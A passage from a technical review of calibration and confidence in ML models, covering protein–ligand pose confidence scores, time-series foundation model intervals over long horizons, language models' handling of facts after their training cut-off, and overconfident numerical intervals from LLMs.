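Picking the pose with the highest ipTM from the 25 succeeded 60.4% of the time, compared with 58.6% for a random choice. One reason for the small gain is that in about three-quarters of the sets, the poses were either all correct or all incorrect, so the choice couldn't matter. In the mixed sets, ipTM raised the success rate from 54.3% to 61.4%, a useful but modest gain. On the 90 least similar ligands, *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* found that choosing by confidence raised AlphaFold 3's success rate from 25.6% to 28.9%.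 For two of the four models in that comparison, choosing by confidence did slightly worse than choosing at random.

A user also needs to know whether to trust the chosen pose at all. For this, Broster and colleagues devised the CORE score, which measures how closely other poses in the set reproduce each pose:

CORE = 1 − average of min(δ, 2 Å) / 2 Å

The average covers the distances δ (in RMSD) from each of the 25 poses to its three nearest neighbours. Suppose 20 poses form a tight group in which these distances are all 0.4 Å, while the other five are more than 2 Å from every other pose. Each grouped pose has a penalty of 0.2 and each isolated pose a penalty of 1, so the average penalty is 0.36 and the score is 0.64. If all 25 poses were in the tight group, the score would be 0.8.

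The score doesn't show whether the poses form one group or several. If 13 poses formed one tight group and 12 formed another elsewhere in the pocket, the score would also be 0.8, because every pose would still have three close neighbours. A user would therefore want to look at the poses as well as the score.

The researchers compared CORE with ipTM using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (ROC AUC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. For example, if three correct predictions score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 and two incorrect ones score 0.7 and 0.5, the correct prediction has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 0.83.

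The results below are averages over the seven models. They count a prediction as correct only if it also passes checks of physical plausibility:

| Measure | ROC AUC | Correct in the highest-scoring tenth | Correct in the lowest-scoring tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE score | 0.866 | 96.1% | 5.8% |
| ipTM | 0.757 | 92.1% | 27.3% |
| Chemical similarity of the ligand to training ligands | 0.689 | 80.8% | 24.9% |

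Pose agreement and ipTM differ little among the highest-scoring predictions. Agreement is mainly better at identifying failures. If a laboratory discarded the 10% of predictions with the lowest ipTM, more than a quarter of those discarded would be correct. Measuring agreement matters more than the exact formula used, since the average distance between all pairs of poses had an AUC of 0.848.

Broster and colleagues also split the complexes into four groups by their similarity to the training set, which tests ranking among the unfamiliar cases themselves:

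| Similarity to training structures | ROC AUC of CORE | ROC AUC of ipTM |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.853 | 0.801 |
| Second lowest | 0.810 | 0.728 |
| Second highest | 0.812 | 0.703 |
| Highest | 0.860 | 0.761 |

Both measures could still rank predictions in the least familiar group, and ipTM did best there. Perhaps errors on unfamiliar complexes are often large, as with the ligands placed in the wrong receptor pocket, and therefore easier to detect.

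High agreement does appear to be slightly weaker evidence for unfamiliar complexes. Of the 205 predictions in the top quarter for agreement but the bottom quarter for similarity to the training set, 82.4% were correct. Across the whole benchmark, 87.3% were correct even with a looser cutoff, the top half for agreement. This loss of reliability is much smaller than in the ipTM example above. Of the 212 predictions with high similarity but low agreement, only 30.7% were correct.

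### When all the poses are wrong in the same way

All 25 poses come from a single trained network and differ only in their random starting points, so they can share an error, as the carbon networks did under compression. The poses in a fully correct set must be close to one another. Incorrect poses usually scatter, but sometimes they also lie close together. The average distance between poses is 3.11 Å in fully incorrect sets and 0.30 Å in fully correct ones.

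The protein cereblon is open on its own and closes when certain drugs bind to it. Abramson and colleagues found that AlphaFold 3 predicted the closed form with or without a drug. All ten samples of the protein without a drug were closed, so a user who relied on agreement between samples would have trusted a wrong prediction.

For one complex in Runs N' Poses, Chai-1 produced 25 similar poses with a CORE score of 0.885. None was correct, though their median RMSD of 2.23 Å was close to the 2 Å limit. The complex had a similarity of 90 to the training set, so shared errors can occur on familiar inputs too. Škrinjar and colleagues warn that a small change to a ligand can alter how it binds, while the model still predicts the pose it learned for the original with high confidence. Agreement between poses could be most misleading in such cases.

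Running a second co-folding model is only a partial safeguard. Kim and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between the errors of AlphaFold 3 and Chai-1 on Mac1, and many of the large errors were similar in both. AlphaFold 3's errors had a correlation of 0.45 with those of a physics-based docking program, so docking would be a more independent check, although it was less accurate overall.

### Confidence in a structure and evidence of activity

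Protein designers often use the same confidence scores to choose which of thousands of computer-generated proteins to test in the laboratory, picking those whose structures were predicted with the most confidence. *Confident and Wrong* (LoPrete and Jeremić, 2026) compared this strategy with two others for redesigning lanmodulin, a natural protein that binds rare-earth metals. The redesigned proteins were meant to separate terbium from dysprosium, two neighbouring elements with very similar chemistry.

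The first strategy generated about 10,000 proteins around hypothetical binding sites and kept 93 after filtering by pLDDT and other criteria. The second used a model called DISCO to generate sequences and structures together around the metal, without further filtering. The third used a model that LoPrete and Jeremić had trained on binding measurements for about 2,500 proteins, many of them variants of lanmodulin. They then tried to produce all 297 designs and measured how tightly each expressed protein bound terbium. The last two columns show how well two scores separated binders from non-binders within each group. One is Boltz-2's overall structural confidence and the other is the affinity predicted by the third strategy's model.

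| Strategy | Expressed | Bound terbium | AUC of structural confidence | AUC of predicted affinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered by structural confidence | 90 of 93 | 15 (16.7%) | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| Generated with DISCO | 76 of 104 | 47 (61.8%) | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| Guided by binding measurements | 96 of 100 | 80 (83.3%) | 0.85 | 0.92 |

The group with the highest structural confidence had by far the fewest binders. This doesn't establish that selecting on confidence "inverted the outcome", as LoPrete and Jeremić conclude, because the strategies also generated their candidates differently. They acknowledge that some may have moved further from a protein already known to work. The filter may even have helped, if the unfiltered designs were worse still. A fairer test of the filter would have included a random sample of the original 10,000 proteins.

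The comparison within each group is better evidence, because it holds the generation method fixed. In two of the three groups, structural confidence was close to chance at predicting function. This is partly expected in the filtered group, where all the designs had similarly high scores, but the DISCO designs had no such filter. The third group's AUC of 0.85 shows that confidence can sometimes predict function, but a designer wouldn't know in advance when it does. The evidence covers only one protein family and comes from employees of Aether Biomachines, which keeps the data private.

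Despite the paper's title, the scores may have been correct. LoPrete and Jeremić measured binding but did not determine the designs' structures, so the 75 non-binders in the filtered group may have folded exactly as predicted. A protein can have a stable, predictable shape and still not bind a terbium ion. Developers train pLDDT on the difference between predicted and experimental structures, and those data don't record whether a protein does anything useful.

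Kim and colleagues found a similar gap for small molecules. They took compounds that laboratories had already tested against three proteins and checked whether several scores could separate binders from non-binders. These are the ROC AUCs:

| Target | AlphaFold 3 pLDDT of the ligand | Boltz-2 predicted affinity | Docking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ₂ receptor | 0.56 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| AmpC β-lactamase | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
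| Dopamine D4 receptor | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The docking scores had an advantage because the original researchers had chosen the compounds by docking. But Boltz-2's affinity predictions, which are trained on binding data, also did better than AlphaFold 3's confidence on all three targets. AlphaFold 3 places every ligand in the structure, whether or not it binds, and pLDDT estimates only how accurate that placement is.

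Predicted affinity was also a poor substitute for a confidence score when judging poses on Mac1. Boltz-2's predicted affinity had a correlation of 0.6 with measured potency, but its AUC for identifying correct poses was only 0.54, compared with 0.75 for the same model's ligand ipTM.

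## Forecasts past the trained horizon and the training cut-off

Every forecast extrapolates in time, even if the values stay within a familiar range. A time-series model learns to predict a certain number of steps ahead, called its horizon, and users often want forecasts further ahead than that. A language model learns from text up to a certain date, called its training cut-off, and users ask it about later events or facts that have since changed.

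### How time-series foundation models express uncertainty

A time series is a sequence of measurements at regular intervals, such as hourly electricity demand. Time-series foundation models are networks trained on large collections of series from many fields. Like TabPFN, they make predictions on new data without further training. The user supplies recent values, called the context, and the model returns a probability distribution for the value at each future step.

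*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) sorts the models by how they represent this distribution:

| Form | What the model produces for each step | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Density | The parameters of a formula, such as a mixture of bell curves | Moirai 1.1 |
| Bins | A probability for each of many ranges of values | Chronos-T5, TabPFN-TS |
| Quantiles | Values that the outcome should stay below with a probability of 10%, 20% and so on | Chronos-Bolt, TimesFM, Moirai 2.0, TiRex |
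| Sampled paths | Many possible futures, whose spread is the uncertainty | Sundial |

The form of a model's forecast affects which intervals a user can get. If a model gives only the nine quantiles from 10% to 90%, the widest interval is the 80% interval between the first and last.

### Feeding predictions back in

When a user needs 256 steps from a model with a horizon of 64, the usual solution is autoregressive forecasting. The model predicts 64 steps, adds its predictions to the context as if they were measurements, and predicts the next 64. AI weather models also forecast this way.

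The simplest version adds only the median prediction, which discards the uncertainty. In a random walk, for example, each step adds an independent random change with standard deviation σ. The variances of these changes add up, so the standard deviation after n steps is √n σ, or 8σ after 64 steps.

Suppose a model perfectly predicts the distribution of a random walk up to 16 steps ahead, where each step has standard deviation σ. Its band widens correctly to 4σ at step 16. To forecast further, the model adds its median forecasts to the input and restarts from the last one, which for a random walk equals the last measured value. At step 17 the band is only 1σ, although the true spread is 4.1σ. At step 64 the band is back at 4σ, half the true spread, so a 90% interval contains only 59% of outcomes. At step 49, just after the last restart, it contains 19%. A real model might do even worse, because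 the added medians form a flat line and could make the series look less variable than it is.

Adler, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, describe two methods that carry some of the uncertainty forward. Moirai 2.0 uses branching, which makes nine copies of the context and extends each with a different quantile of the forecast. Each copy then produces nine new quantiles, and the model reduces these 81 values to nine by taking their quantiles. In the other method, which uses trajectories, the model draws random values from its forecast, adds them to the context and continues forecasting. It repeats the whole process many times (100 in their experiments).

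These are the results for the random walk at step 64, again with restarts every 16 steps:

| What the model adds to the context | Half-width of the 80% interval | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| The median | 5.1σ | 48% |
| Nine quantiles, in separate copies (branching) | 6.2σ | 56% |
| Random draws (trajectories) | 10.3σ | 80% |

Branching does only slightly better than the median because the nine quantiles leave out the outermost tenth on each side. Their variance is about 60% of the bell curve's, and the model loses part of the spread again at each restart. With enough trajectories, the full spread accumulates.

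Simulated trajectories work perfectly for a random walk because its future depends only on its last value. The method Adler and colleagues describe draws each value in a block separately, so the simulated path is more jagged than a real series. This could mislead a model that uses the direction of several recent values.

### Calibration at 64 steps and at 256

Adler and colleagues tested five foundation models on six datasets. For comparison they used ARIMA, a classical statistical model, and N-BEATS, a neural network that they trained separately on each dataset. They measured calibration error at the nine quantiles from 10% to 90%, using the share of outcomes below each predicted quantile, and treat values below 0.05 as good. These are the errors for forecasts of up to 64 steps:

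| Dataset | Five foundation models | N-BEATS | ARIMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product reviews, hourly | 0.012–0.015 | 0.061 | 0.176 |
| Shop sales, daily | 0.031–0.052 | 0.108 | 0.131 |
| Blood glucose, every 5 minutes | 0.031–0.050 | 0.092 | 0.141 |
| Heart rate, every second | 0.048–0.077 | 0.121 | 0.204 |
| Reported crimes, daily | 0.014–0.035 | 0.103 | 0.168 |
| Patent filings, monthly | 0.154–0.259 | 0.242 | 0.247 |

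On the first five datasets, the foundation models' intervals were not consistently too narrow or too wide, while both comparison models' intervals were too wide. Calibration generally worsened as the models forecast further ahead, but on reviews, sales and crimes the calibration error was still around 0.05 or less at step 64.

Good calibration didn't require accurate predictions. On blood glucose, the foundation models' average error was about six times the average change between neighbouring measurements, but their intervals were wide enough to reflect this. On patents, their average error was more than ten times the typical monthly change, and every model was overconfident. A 64-step forecast in that dataset covers more than five years, so the series had time to move well away from recent levels.

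Adler and colleagues extended the forecasts on four of the datasets to 256 steps, in blocks of between 16 and 128 steps. All the autoregressive forecasts were overconfident. Trajectories were better calibrated than branching at the same block length, and longer blocks improved calibration for both methods. With branching in blocks of 16 or 32 steps, the share of outcomes inside the intervals was often more than 15 percentage points too low, averaged over nominal levels from 20% to 80%.

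The random walk predicts this ordering. Much of the overconfidence seems to come from how the models reuse their forecasts, since the same networks were well calibrated over 64 steps. TiRex and YingLong can predict distant steps without adding earlier predictions to the context. They tended to be better calibrated at 256 steps and had no significant bias towards narrow or wide intervals. They also need far less computation than generating 100 trajectories.

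But sampling alone doesn't guarantee good calibration. Chronos-T5 samples its forecasts one step at a time, much like the trajectory method, but was among the worst-calibrated models in *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models*, even on short tasks. If the distribution for each step is too narrow, sampling from it carries the error forward.

### Errors that cancel between near and distant steps

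Adler and colleagues calculated each calibration error over all forecast steps together, which can hide errors in opposite directions. Suppose 90% of outcomes fall below the predicted 80% quantile in the nearer half of the steps and 70% do in the more distant half. The pooled share is 80%, so the pooled error is zero, even though the forecast is off by 10 percentage points at every step. Measuring the error at each step and averaging the absolute values would show the 10-point error.

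*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* compares the two measures for 14 models on 55 dataset configurations. The step-by-step error was larger for 98% of the model–dataset pairs, by 40% on average. Twenty-one configurations also had longer tasks, and these are the errors averaged over all models:

| Task | Average number of steps | Pooled error | Step-by-step error | Error at the worst step |
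|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 49 | 0.056 | 0.073 | 0.130 |
| Medium | 491 | 0.085 | 0.125 | 0.260 |
| Long | 737 | 0.097 | 0.144 | 0.297 |

The step-by-step error doubled from the short to the long tasks. The last column grows partly because longer tasks have more steps to pick the worst from. The difference between the pooled and step-by-step errors nearly tripled, from 0.017 to 0.047, so pooling hides more error on longer tasks.

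These measures don't distinguish between intervals that became too narrow with distance and intervals that became too wide. Adler and colleagues found that autoregressive forecasts were overconfident at 256 steps, so intervals that are too narrow are the more likely problem for models that feed their predictions back in as input. On the short tasks, Sundial was the clearest case of overconfidence, with 80% intervals that contained only 40% of outcomes.

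For other models, the direction of the error can change from step to step. Moirai-Small's forecasts of hourly traffic speeds in Seattle had a pooled error of only 0.008, which would normally count as excellent. The step-by-step error was 0.098, because the errors rose and fell with the time of day and reached 38 percentage points at some steps. A planner using the forecast for one particular hour tomorrow would face the full error for that hour. Distance in time therefore only partly explains poor coverage at a given step.

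### What recalibration repaired

The evaluation also tested whether a simple correction could fix the intervals. Isotonic recalibration compares past forecasts with outcomes and relabels the quantiles. If only 70% of past outcomes fell below the predicted 80% quantile, the method relabels that quantile as the 70% quantile. The researchers fitted the correction to the earliest 20% of forecasts in each series where possible and tested it on the later ones.

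Recalibration reduced the step-by-step error for 62% of model–dataset pairs. On average, it reduced the pooled error by 37% and the step-by-step error by 19%. In one of the best examples, it raised the share of daily traffic speeds that fell within Chronos-2's 90% intervals from 77% to 91%.

The gains were largest for the models with the worst pooled calibration. Pooled error fell by 51% to 62% for Chronos-T5, TimesFM-2.5 and Sundial, and by 9% to 24% for the Moirai and Chronos-Bolt models. When the researchers chose the fitting cases at random from the whole period, the average reduction rose from 37% to 67%. A real forecaster can't fit a correction on forecasts from the test period, as this version did. The larger reduction from doing so suggests that the right correction changes over time.

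Recalibration has limited effect on the step-by-step error because it applies the same relabelling to every step. In the earlier example, 90% of outcomes fell below the 80% quantile at near steps and 70% at distant ones. Using a higher quantile would bring the distant steps closer to 80% but move the near ones further from it. The paper proves that no single relabelling can reduce the step-by-step error below half the original difference between the two measures. On the Seattle traffic forecasts, recalibration increased the step-by-step error on later data from 0.105 to 0.117.

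A separate correction for each forecast step avoids this limit but needs enough past outcomes at every horizon. *Bias-Corrected Adaptive Conformal Inference for Multi-Horizon Time Series Forecasting* (Lade, Sai Krishna J. and Kumar, 2026) applies this kind of correction to conformal intervals, which adjust only after outcomes arrive.

### Questions about events after the training cut-off

Language models have a different limit, the date their training data ends. A question about last month's election may look like thousands of questions in the training data, but the data can't contain the answer if training ended before the election. A well-calibrated model should be less confident about such questions, or decline to answer them.

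Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, tested this with 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025, about seven for each week. They chose events with outcomes that nobody could have predicted reliably, such as the final score of a tennis match. The prompt told models to write "I don't know" rather than speculate. Another language model scored the answers from 0 to 2, and a statistical method found the dates at which each model's scores dropped.

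Every model discussed in detail declined a larger share of questions after the detected cut-off, but the size of the increase varied widely. Grok-4's share rose from 6.5% to 77%. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o both declined 99% of questions after their last detected drop.

Whether refusals rose enough depends on how good the remaining answers were. Assuming that declined questions score 0, dividing the average score by the share of questions attempted gives the last column:

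| Model | Events | Declined | Average score | Score per attempted answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Up to February 2023 | 28.7% | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | February 2023 to December 2024 | 46.8% | 0.93 | 1.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | After December 2024 | 95.1% | 0.05 | about 1.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Up to September 2023 | 5.9% | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | After September 2023 | 32.2% | 0.19 | 0.28 |
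| Gemma 3 4B | Up to January 2024 | 0.4% | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Gemma 3 4B | After January 2024 | 12.6% | 0.14 | 0.16 |

Claude Sonnet 4 apparently had patchier knowledge of events from 2023 and 2024, but it also declined more questions about them, and its answers were as good as those about earlier events. It attempted so few questions about events after December 2024 that its score of about 1.0 probably rests on fewer than twenty answers. GPT-OSS-120B and Gemma 3 4B also declined more often after their cut-offs, but they still attempted most questions about later events and got nearly all of them wrong.

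Developers can train a model to decline questions about anything after a certain date, so refusals don't necessarily show that the model detects gaps in its knowledge. Grok-4 is some evidence against this explanation, because its refusals didn't follow the cut-off it gave. It gave November 2023, but it answered most questions about 2024 correctly and began declining in large numbers only for events from late 2024. GPT-OSS-120B gave September 2021 as its cut-off, about two years before its scores dropped.

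The test also favoured the models because the prompt invited them to admit ignorance and many questions included a date. Pęzik and colleagues give an example with neither cue. They asked Llama 3.1 70B whether a certain level of lead in factory workers' blood required intervention. Its answer cited older, less protective US thresholds, omitted a stricter EU limit from February 2024, and gave no indication that the information might be out of date.

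### Facts that changed after the cut-off

The lead question resembles the earlier example of a patient with a cough during the pandemic, where the input is familiar but the right answer has changed. Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) studied such cases in *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*. They collected 1,342 facts about heads of government, sports coaches, chairs of organisations and company owners, with the dates of each change, and wrote 3,511 questions about particular years.

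One can estimate how quickly confidence in such facts should fall. If a position changes hands at an average rate of ρ times a year, and changes are equally likely at any time, the probability of at least one change in t years is

1 − exp(−ρt)

A coaching job that changes hands every two years on average has a 78% chance of having changed hands after three years. For a post that changes every ten years, the chance is 26%. A model given only these rates should be much less confident about who holds the coaching job.

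Elbadry and colleagues tested six models with up to 9 billion parameters and training cut-offs between September 2022 and June 2024. They asked each model about years after its cut-off and checked whether several measures could separate facts that had changed from facts that had not. The measures included the probability of the answer's words, the entropy (how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next words) and the agreement between repeated answers. Averaged over the six models, measures based on the models' outputs had ROC AUCs between 0.49 and 0.54, close to chance, which means the models were about as confident in facts that had changed as in facts that hadn't.

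The networks' internal activity did contain information about which facts had changed. A linear probe is a weighted sum of the activity at one layer of a network, with weights fitted to labelled examples. Probes trained to detect changed facts reached ROC AUCs between 0.80 and 0.93 on facts that were not in the probes' training data. Probes trained to detect errors or uncertainty were close to chance on the same task.

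The probe could have just learned which positions change hands often. To test this, Elbadry and colleagues compared it with the formula above, applied to each position's own history. On the 92% of questions about positions with at least one earlier change, the formula reached 0.71 and the probe 0.91. On the rest, where the formula predicts no change, the probe reached 0.78.

They also gave pairs of models with different cut-offs the same questions about facts that had changed between the two dates. The model with the earlier cut-off received the higher probe score in at least 97.5% of cases. The wording of the questions can't explain this difference. But each model had its own probe, trained on labels that depended on its cut-off, so part of the difference may come from the probes rather than from what the models had learned.

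A successful probe shows that the information is present and that an outside observer can extract it with labelled examples. It doesn't show that the model uses the information when it answers, and the chance-level results for output confidence suggest that these models mostly didn't. The study measured word probabilities and repeated answers, so the models might still express doubt if a user asked how sure they were. Larger models might also behave differently.

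The internal signal could still help decide which answers to check. In a simulation that checked 20% of answers against an up-to-date database, selecting answers with the probe caught 63% of the outdated ones, compared with 49% for the formula and 45% for the entropy of the answer's first word. Random selection would be expected to catch 20%. Entropy does better here than in the previous test, perhaps because it can help detect some wrong answers even if it doesn't indicate whether the fact has changed.

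### Forecasts from collected evidence

Many forecasting systems give the language model recent news, so that it doesn't have to rely on what it learned before its cut-off. The model must then judge how much this evidence implies about an event days or months away. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LEAP*, compared two ways of making this judgement. In the common method, the model reads all the evidence in a single prompt and gives a forecast. LEAP has the model assess each piece of evidence separately, then combines the assessments with a formula:

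1. Start from a prior, which is a probability based on past data or background knowledge.
2. For each piece of evidence, have the model judge how strongly it supports or opposes each possible outcome, without seeing the other evidence.
3. Group evidence that comes from the same source and keep one item from each group.
4. Convert the judgements into likelihoods and update the prior with Bayes' rule.

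For a yes-or-no outcome, strong support means that the evidence has roughly an 85% probability if the outcome is true and 15% if it is false. Starting from 50%, one such item raises the forecast to 85%, and a second independent item raises it to 97%. If both items are news articles about the same report, LEAP counts only one, so the forecast stays at 85%. A person or model reading both articles together could easily count the report twice.

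Chen and colleagues tested GPT-5.4-mini's calibration on 60 tasks. Overconfidence, measured as the average amount by which confidence exceeded accuracy, counting only the cases where it did, was 0.317 with the single prompt and 0.150 with LEAP. They also grouped the tasks by the time between collecting the evidence and learning the answer, which was 7, 30 or 60 days. Overconfidence was lower with LEAP than with the single prompt by 13.3 percentage points at 7 days and by 23.3 at 60 days.

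Chen and colleagues explain that the single prompt's forecasts stay confident in one outcome as the evidence becomes more indirect, while LEAP's become less certain. This is plausible because weak evidence leaves a LEAP forecast close to its prior, much as a Gaussian process returns to its prior far from its data. LEAP therefore depends heavily on a sensible prior. Without one, its calibration error rose from 0.088 to 0.213, worse than the single prompt's 0.184.

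The results by horizon are weak evidence about language models in general, though. They only compare two methods, and LEAP's advantage could grow even if it became more overconfident at longer horizons, as long as the other method did so faster. The sample is also small, with sixty tasks split across three horizons, or about twenty each. More than half of the full benchmark consists of adapted research questions with fixed answers, so the date only limits the evidence and there is no future event to predict. A stronger test would use the same questions about real events 60, 30 and 7 days before the outcome and report each method's calibration at each horizon.

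## Language models estimating quantities of different magnitudes

A language model can also give an interval for a quantity, such as next year's silver deficit or the number of pennies needed to cover Pennsylvania. The model usually generates the interval as text, so no formula makes it wider for less familiar quantities, as a Gaussian process or an ensemble might, or even makes a 99% interval wider than a 90% one. The true answers range from fractions to trillions, so researchers can check whether coverage depends on the size of the answer.

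### Intervals for order-of-magnitude questions

*LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) introduced FermiEval, a set of estimation questions from the Science Olympiad, a school competition. Each answer is an exponent of ten. For example, the answer to a question about pennies is 13, meaning roughly 10¹³ pennies, and the answer to one about the force on a served tennis ball is 3, meaning 10³ newtons. The model replies with two whole numbers, L and U, which give an interval from 10ᴸ to 10ᵁ. The researchers used 500 questions to fit corrections and another 500 to test three small, inexpensive models of the time, from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

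Nominal 99% intervals contained the true answer only about 65% of the time on average. Asking for a higher confidence level hardly improved coverage. For GPT-4o-mini, coverage was 63% at a nominal 90%, 59% at 95% and 64% at 99%.

Many of the misses were also large. The interval score at 99% adds 200 points for each order of magnitude between the interval and the true answer, and GPT-4o-mini averaged 238 points per question. If its intervals were a few orders of magnitude wide, nearly all of that score came from misses, and the average miss was about three orders of magnitude. A few enormous misses may account for much of the penalty, since the answers range from 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to 10¹⁰⁰.

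### The perception-tunnel hypothesis

Epstein and colleagues explain the flat coverage by proposing that a model uses only part of its own uncertainty. Suppose that everything the model has learned implies a distribution F for the answer. In each reply, the model treats a slice of F, containing a share β of the probability, as the whole distribution. An interval that contains 1 − α of the slice therefore contains only β(1 − α) of F. The slice's position varies at random between replies.

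If β is 0.65, coverage should be 59% at a nominal 90%, 62% at 95% and 64% at 99%, and it can never exceed 65%. These predictions are close to GPT-4o-mini's results, given that each figure has a standard error of about two percentage points. But the results are equally consistent with a model that gives the same interval whatever confidence level is requested.

Lower levels can separate the two explanations. Under the hypothesis, a 60% interval should have only 60/95 of the coverage of a 95% interval, even if β differs between questions. Bahaj, Rahimi and colleagues (2025), in *Gauging Overprecision in LLMs*, tested GPT-4o-mini and an older model at five levels from 60% to 95%. They used numerical questions about company finances, medicine and general knowledge. The table compares GPT-4o-mini's coverage with the hypothesis:

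| Questions | Coverage at 95% | Coverage at 60% under the hypothesis | Actual coverage at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 21% | 13% | 17% |
| Medicine | 60% | 38% | 60% |
| General knowledge | 67% | 42% | 69% |

On medicine and general knowledge, the requested confidence level made practically no difference, which is consistent with a model that ignores it. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the hypothesis is about continuous uncertainty and some of these questions have exact answers. A model that has worked out an exact answer can give a narrow, correct interval at any confidence level.

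Bahaj and colleagues also report almost no correlation between the requested level and the width of the interval. This is weaker evidence than the flat coverage. The true answers go up to nearly 10 trillion, so the widths for a few huge quantities dominate the correlation and could hide consistent widening on all the other questions.

Epstein and colleagues prove that, if the hypothesis holds, an analyst can recover the correct interval without knowing β by asking the same question many times and taking quantiles of the bounds. For example, with β = 0.65 and a nominal level of 90%, the lower bounds are spread evenly between the 3.25th and 38.25th percentiles of F. Their 5% quantile is a twentieth of the way along that range, at 3.25 + 0.05 × 35 = 5, which is the 5th percentile of F. The same argument works for the upper bounds.

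Data from Bahaj and colleagues allow a rough check of this too. The researchers combined three 95% intervals for each question by taking the lowest lower bound and the highest upper bound. If F is calibrated and the slices vary as the hypothesis requires, combining the intervals should raise GPT-4o-mini's coverage to about 60% on finance, 79% on medicine and 82% on general knowledge. Actual coverage was 36%, 71% and 76%. Repeated answers recovered some of the missing uncertainty, but less than predicted, particularly on finance. Either the answers varied too little or the model's underlying beliefs were wrong as well as truncated.

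### Corrections from held-out errors and token probabilities

Epstein and colleagues tested two other corrections. One was conformal prediction, which moved both ends of every interval outwards by the same number of orders of magnitude.

The other used the model's token probabilities. A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or parts of words and numbers, and calculates a probability for each possible next token. The researchers told GPT-4o-mini to reply with a single integer and used the 20 most probable first tokens as a distribution over exponents. They then added integers in order of probability until the total passed the nominal level. The results for GPT-4o-mini were:

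| Nominal level | Coverage, stated interval | Coverage, token probabilities | Score, stated interval | Score, token probabilities | Score, conformal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% | 27.9 | 33.3 | 20.8 |
| 95% | 59% | 89% | 55.6 | 52.7 | 42.7 |
| 99% | 64% | 90% | 237.6 | 191.0 | 109.0 |

The token probabilities implied much more uncertainty than the intervals the model wrote out. But using these probabilities made the interval score worse at the 90% level, where misses carry a smaller penalty and extra width is harder to justify.

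The conformal correction gave the best score at every level and brought coverage close to nominal for all three models. At the 99% level, it reduced the score by 54% for GPT-4o-mini and by 59% on average. But it adds the same width for every question, so it doesn't widen the intervals any more for unfamiliar quantities than for familiar ones.

### Forecasts of small and large numbers

FermiEval's coverage figures combine answers of all sizes, whereas *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) separates answers by size. The benchmark has 1,000 numerical questions generated from news articles, such as the size of the 2025 silver deficit. The answers became known between September 2025 and January 2026, after the training cut-offs of the 11 models tested. In the main setting, a model could search about 320,000 older news articles before giving a 90% interval.

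Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest coverage (79.1%), then Grok 4 (76.4%) and GPT-5.4 (75.3%). DeepSeek v3.2 had the lowest (61.5%). Most models covered more than 80% of true values between 1 and 10, but coverage fell as the values grew. Above 100,000, most models covered less than 65%, and several covered less than 50%.

The researchers also calculated interval scores from the natural logarithms of the bounds and the true value. On this scale, an interval from 100 to 200 is as wide as one from 1 million to 2 million, and missing by a factor of two adds a penalty of about 14 points at either magnitude. Most models scored above 10 for values over 100,000, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 23.7. So larger absolute errors alone don't explain the poor results for large values. Several models also scored badly on values below 1, perhaps because rates and percentages require a different kind of reasoning.

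Unlike the small models in the earlier tests, these models responded to the requested confidence level. When Qin and Andriushchenko asked three of them for 80%, 90% and 95% intervals, the intervals widened, but too little, and coverage fell further short at higher levels. Leaving the level out of the prompt reduced coverage from 75% to 68% for GPT-5.4 and from 74% to 67% for Claude Opus 4.6.

### Selection, whole numbers and units

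The decline with magnitude may reflect a failure to extrapolate, but it may also have other explanations, such as selection by outcome, which also affected the evaluations of record weather. The group above 100,000 contains a disproportionate number of quantities that turned out higher than anyone could have expected.

To estimate the size of this effect, suppose that true values are spread around 100 with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, and that an ideal forecaster's errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. If the forecaster's 90% intervals extend by a factor of 44 in each direction, they contain 94% of true values near 100 but only 77% of those near 1 million. If they extend by a factor of 1.8, they contain about 90% of both. Forecasts based on recent news should rarely be uncertain by a factor of 44, so selection probably explains only a small part of the decline.

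Whole numbers also make small values easier to cover. If a count is equally likely to be 2, 3 or 4, a forecaster who wants at least 90% coverage must include all three values, which gives 100%. A count in the hundreds of thousands has no such advantage.

A more basic problem is that a large number isn't necessarily an unfamiliar one. The population of Brazil, about 200 million, appears in many documents, while the average number of bicycles per household in a particular village may appear in none. Magnitude also depends on the unit. The answer to the silver question is 117.6 when the deficit is measured in millions of ounces. Measured in ounces, the same deficit would move from the middle of the scale to the top group, although the evidence and the difficulty of the forecast would stay the same.

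The groups may also differ in question type, for example if questions about money and votes are more common among the large values. The decline is good evidence that users should trust these models' intervals less for large values, but much weaker evidence that the models fail because the values are far from their training data.

Across all models in the benchmark, coverage was about 86% when a model searched the news once and 65% when it searched five times. This comparison avoids selection by outcome because it groups forecasts by the number of searches, which was set before the answer was known. Qin and Andriushchenko suggest that models search more on harder questions. If so, the models had some indication of difficulty before answering but didn't widen their intervals enough in response.

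### Dividing width and error by the same number

The benchmark also includes a ranking test, in which every model gave wider intervals where its errors were larger. The researchers take this as evidence that the models adjust their uncertainty to each question's difficulty. They divided both the width and the error by the true value so that large quantities would not dominate the comparison.

This can create a correlation where none exists. Suppose a model gives the same interval, 50 to 150, for every question, so that its width is always 100 and its midpoint always 100:

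| True value | Width ÷ true value | Error of the midpoint ÷ true value |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 4 | 3 |
| 50 | 2 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 0 |
| 200 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
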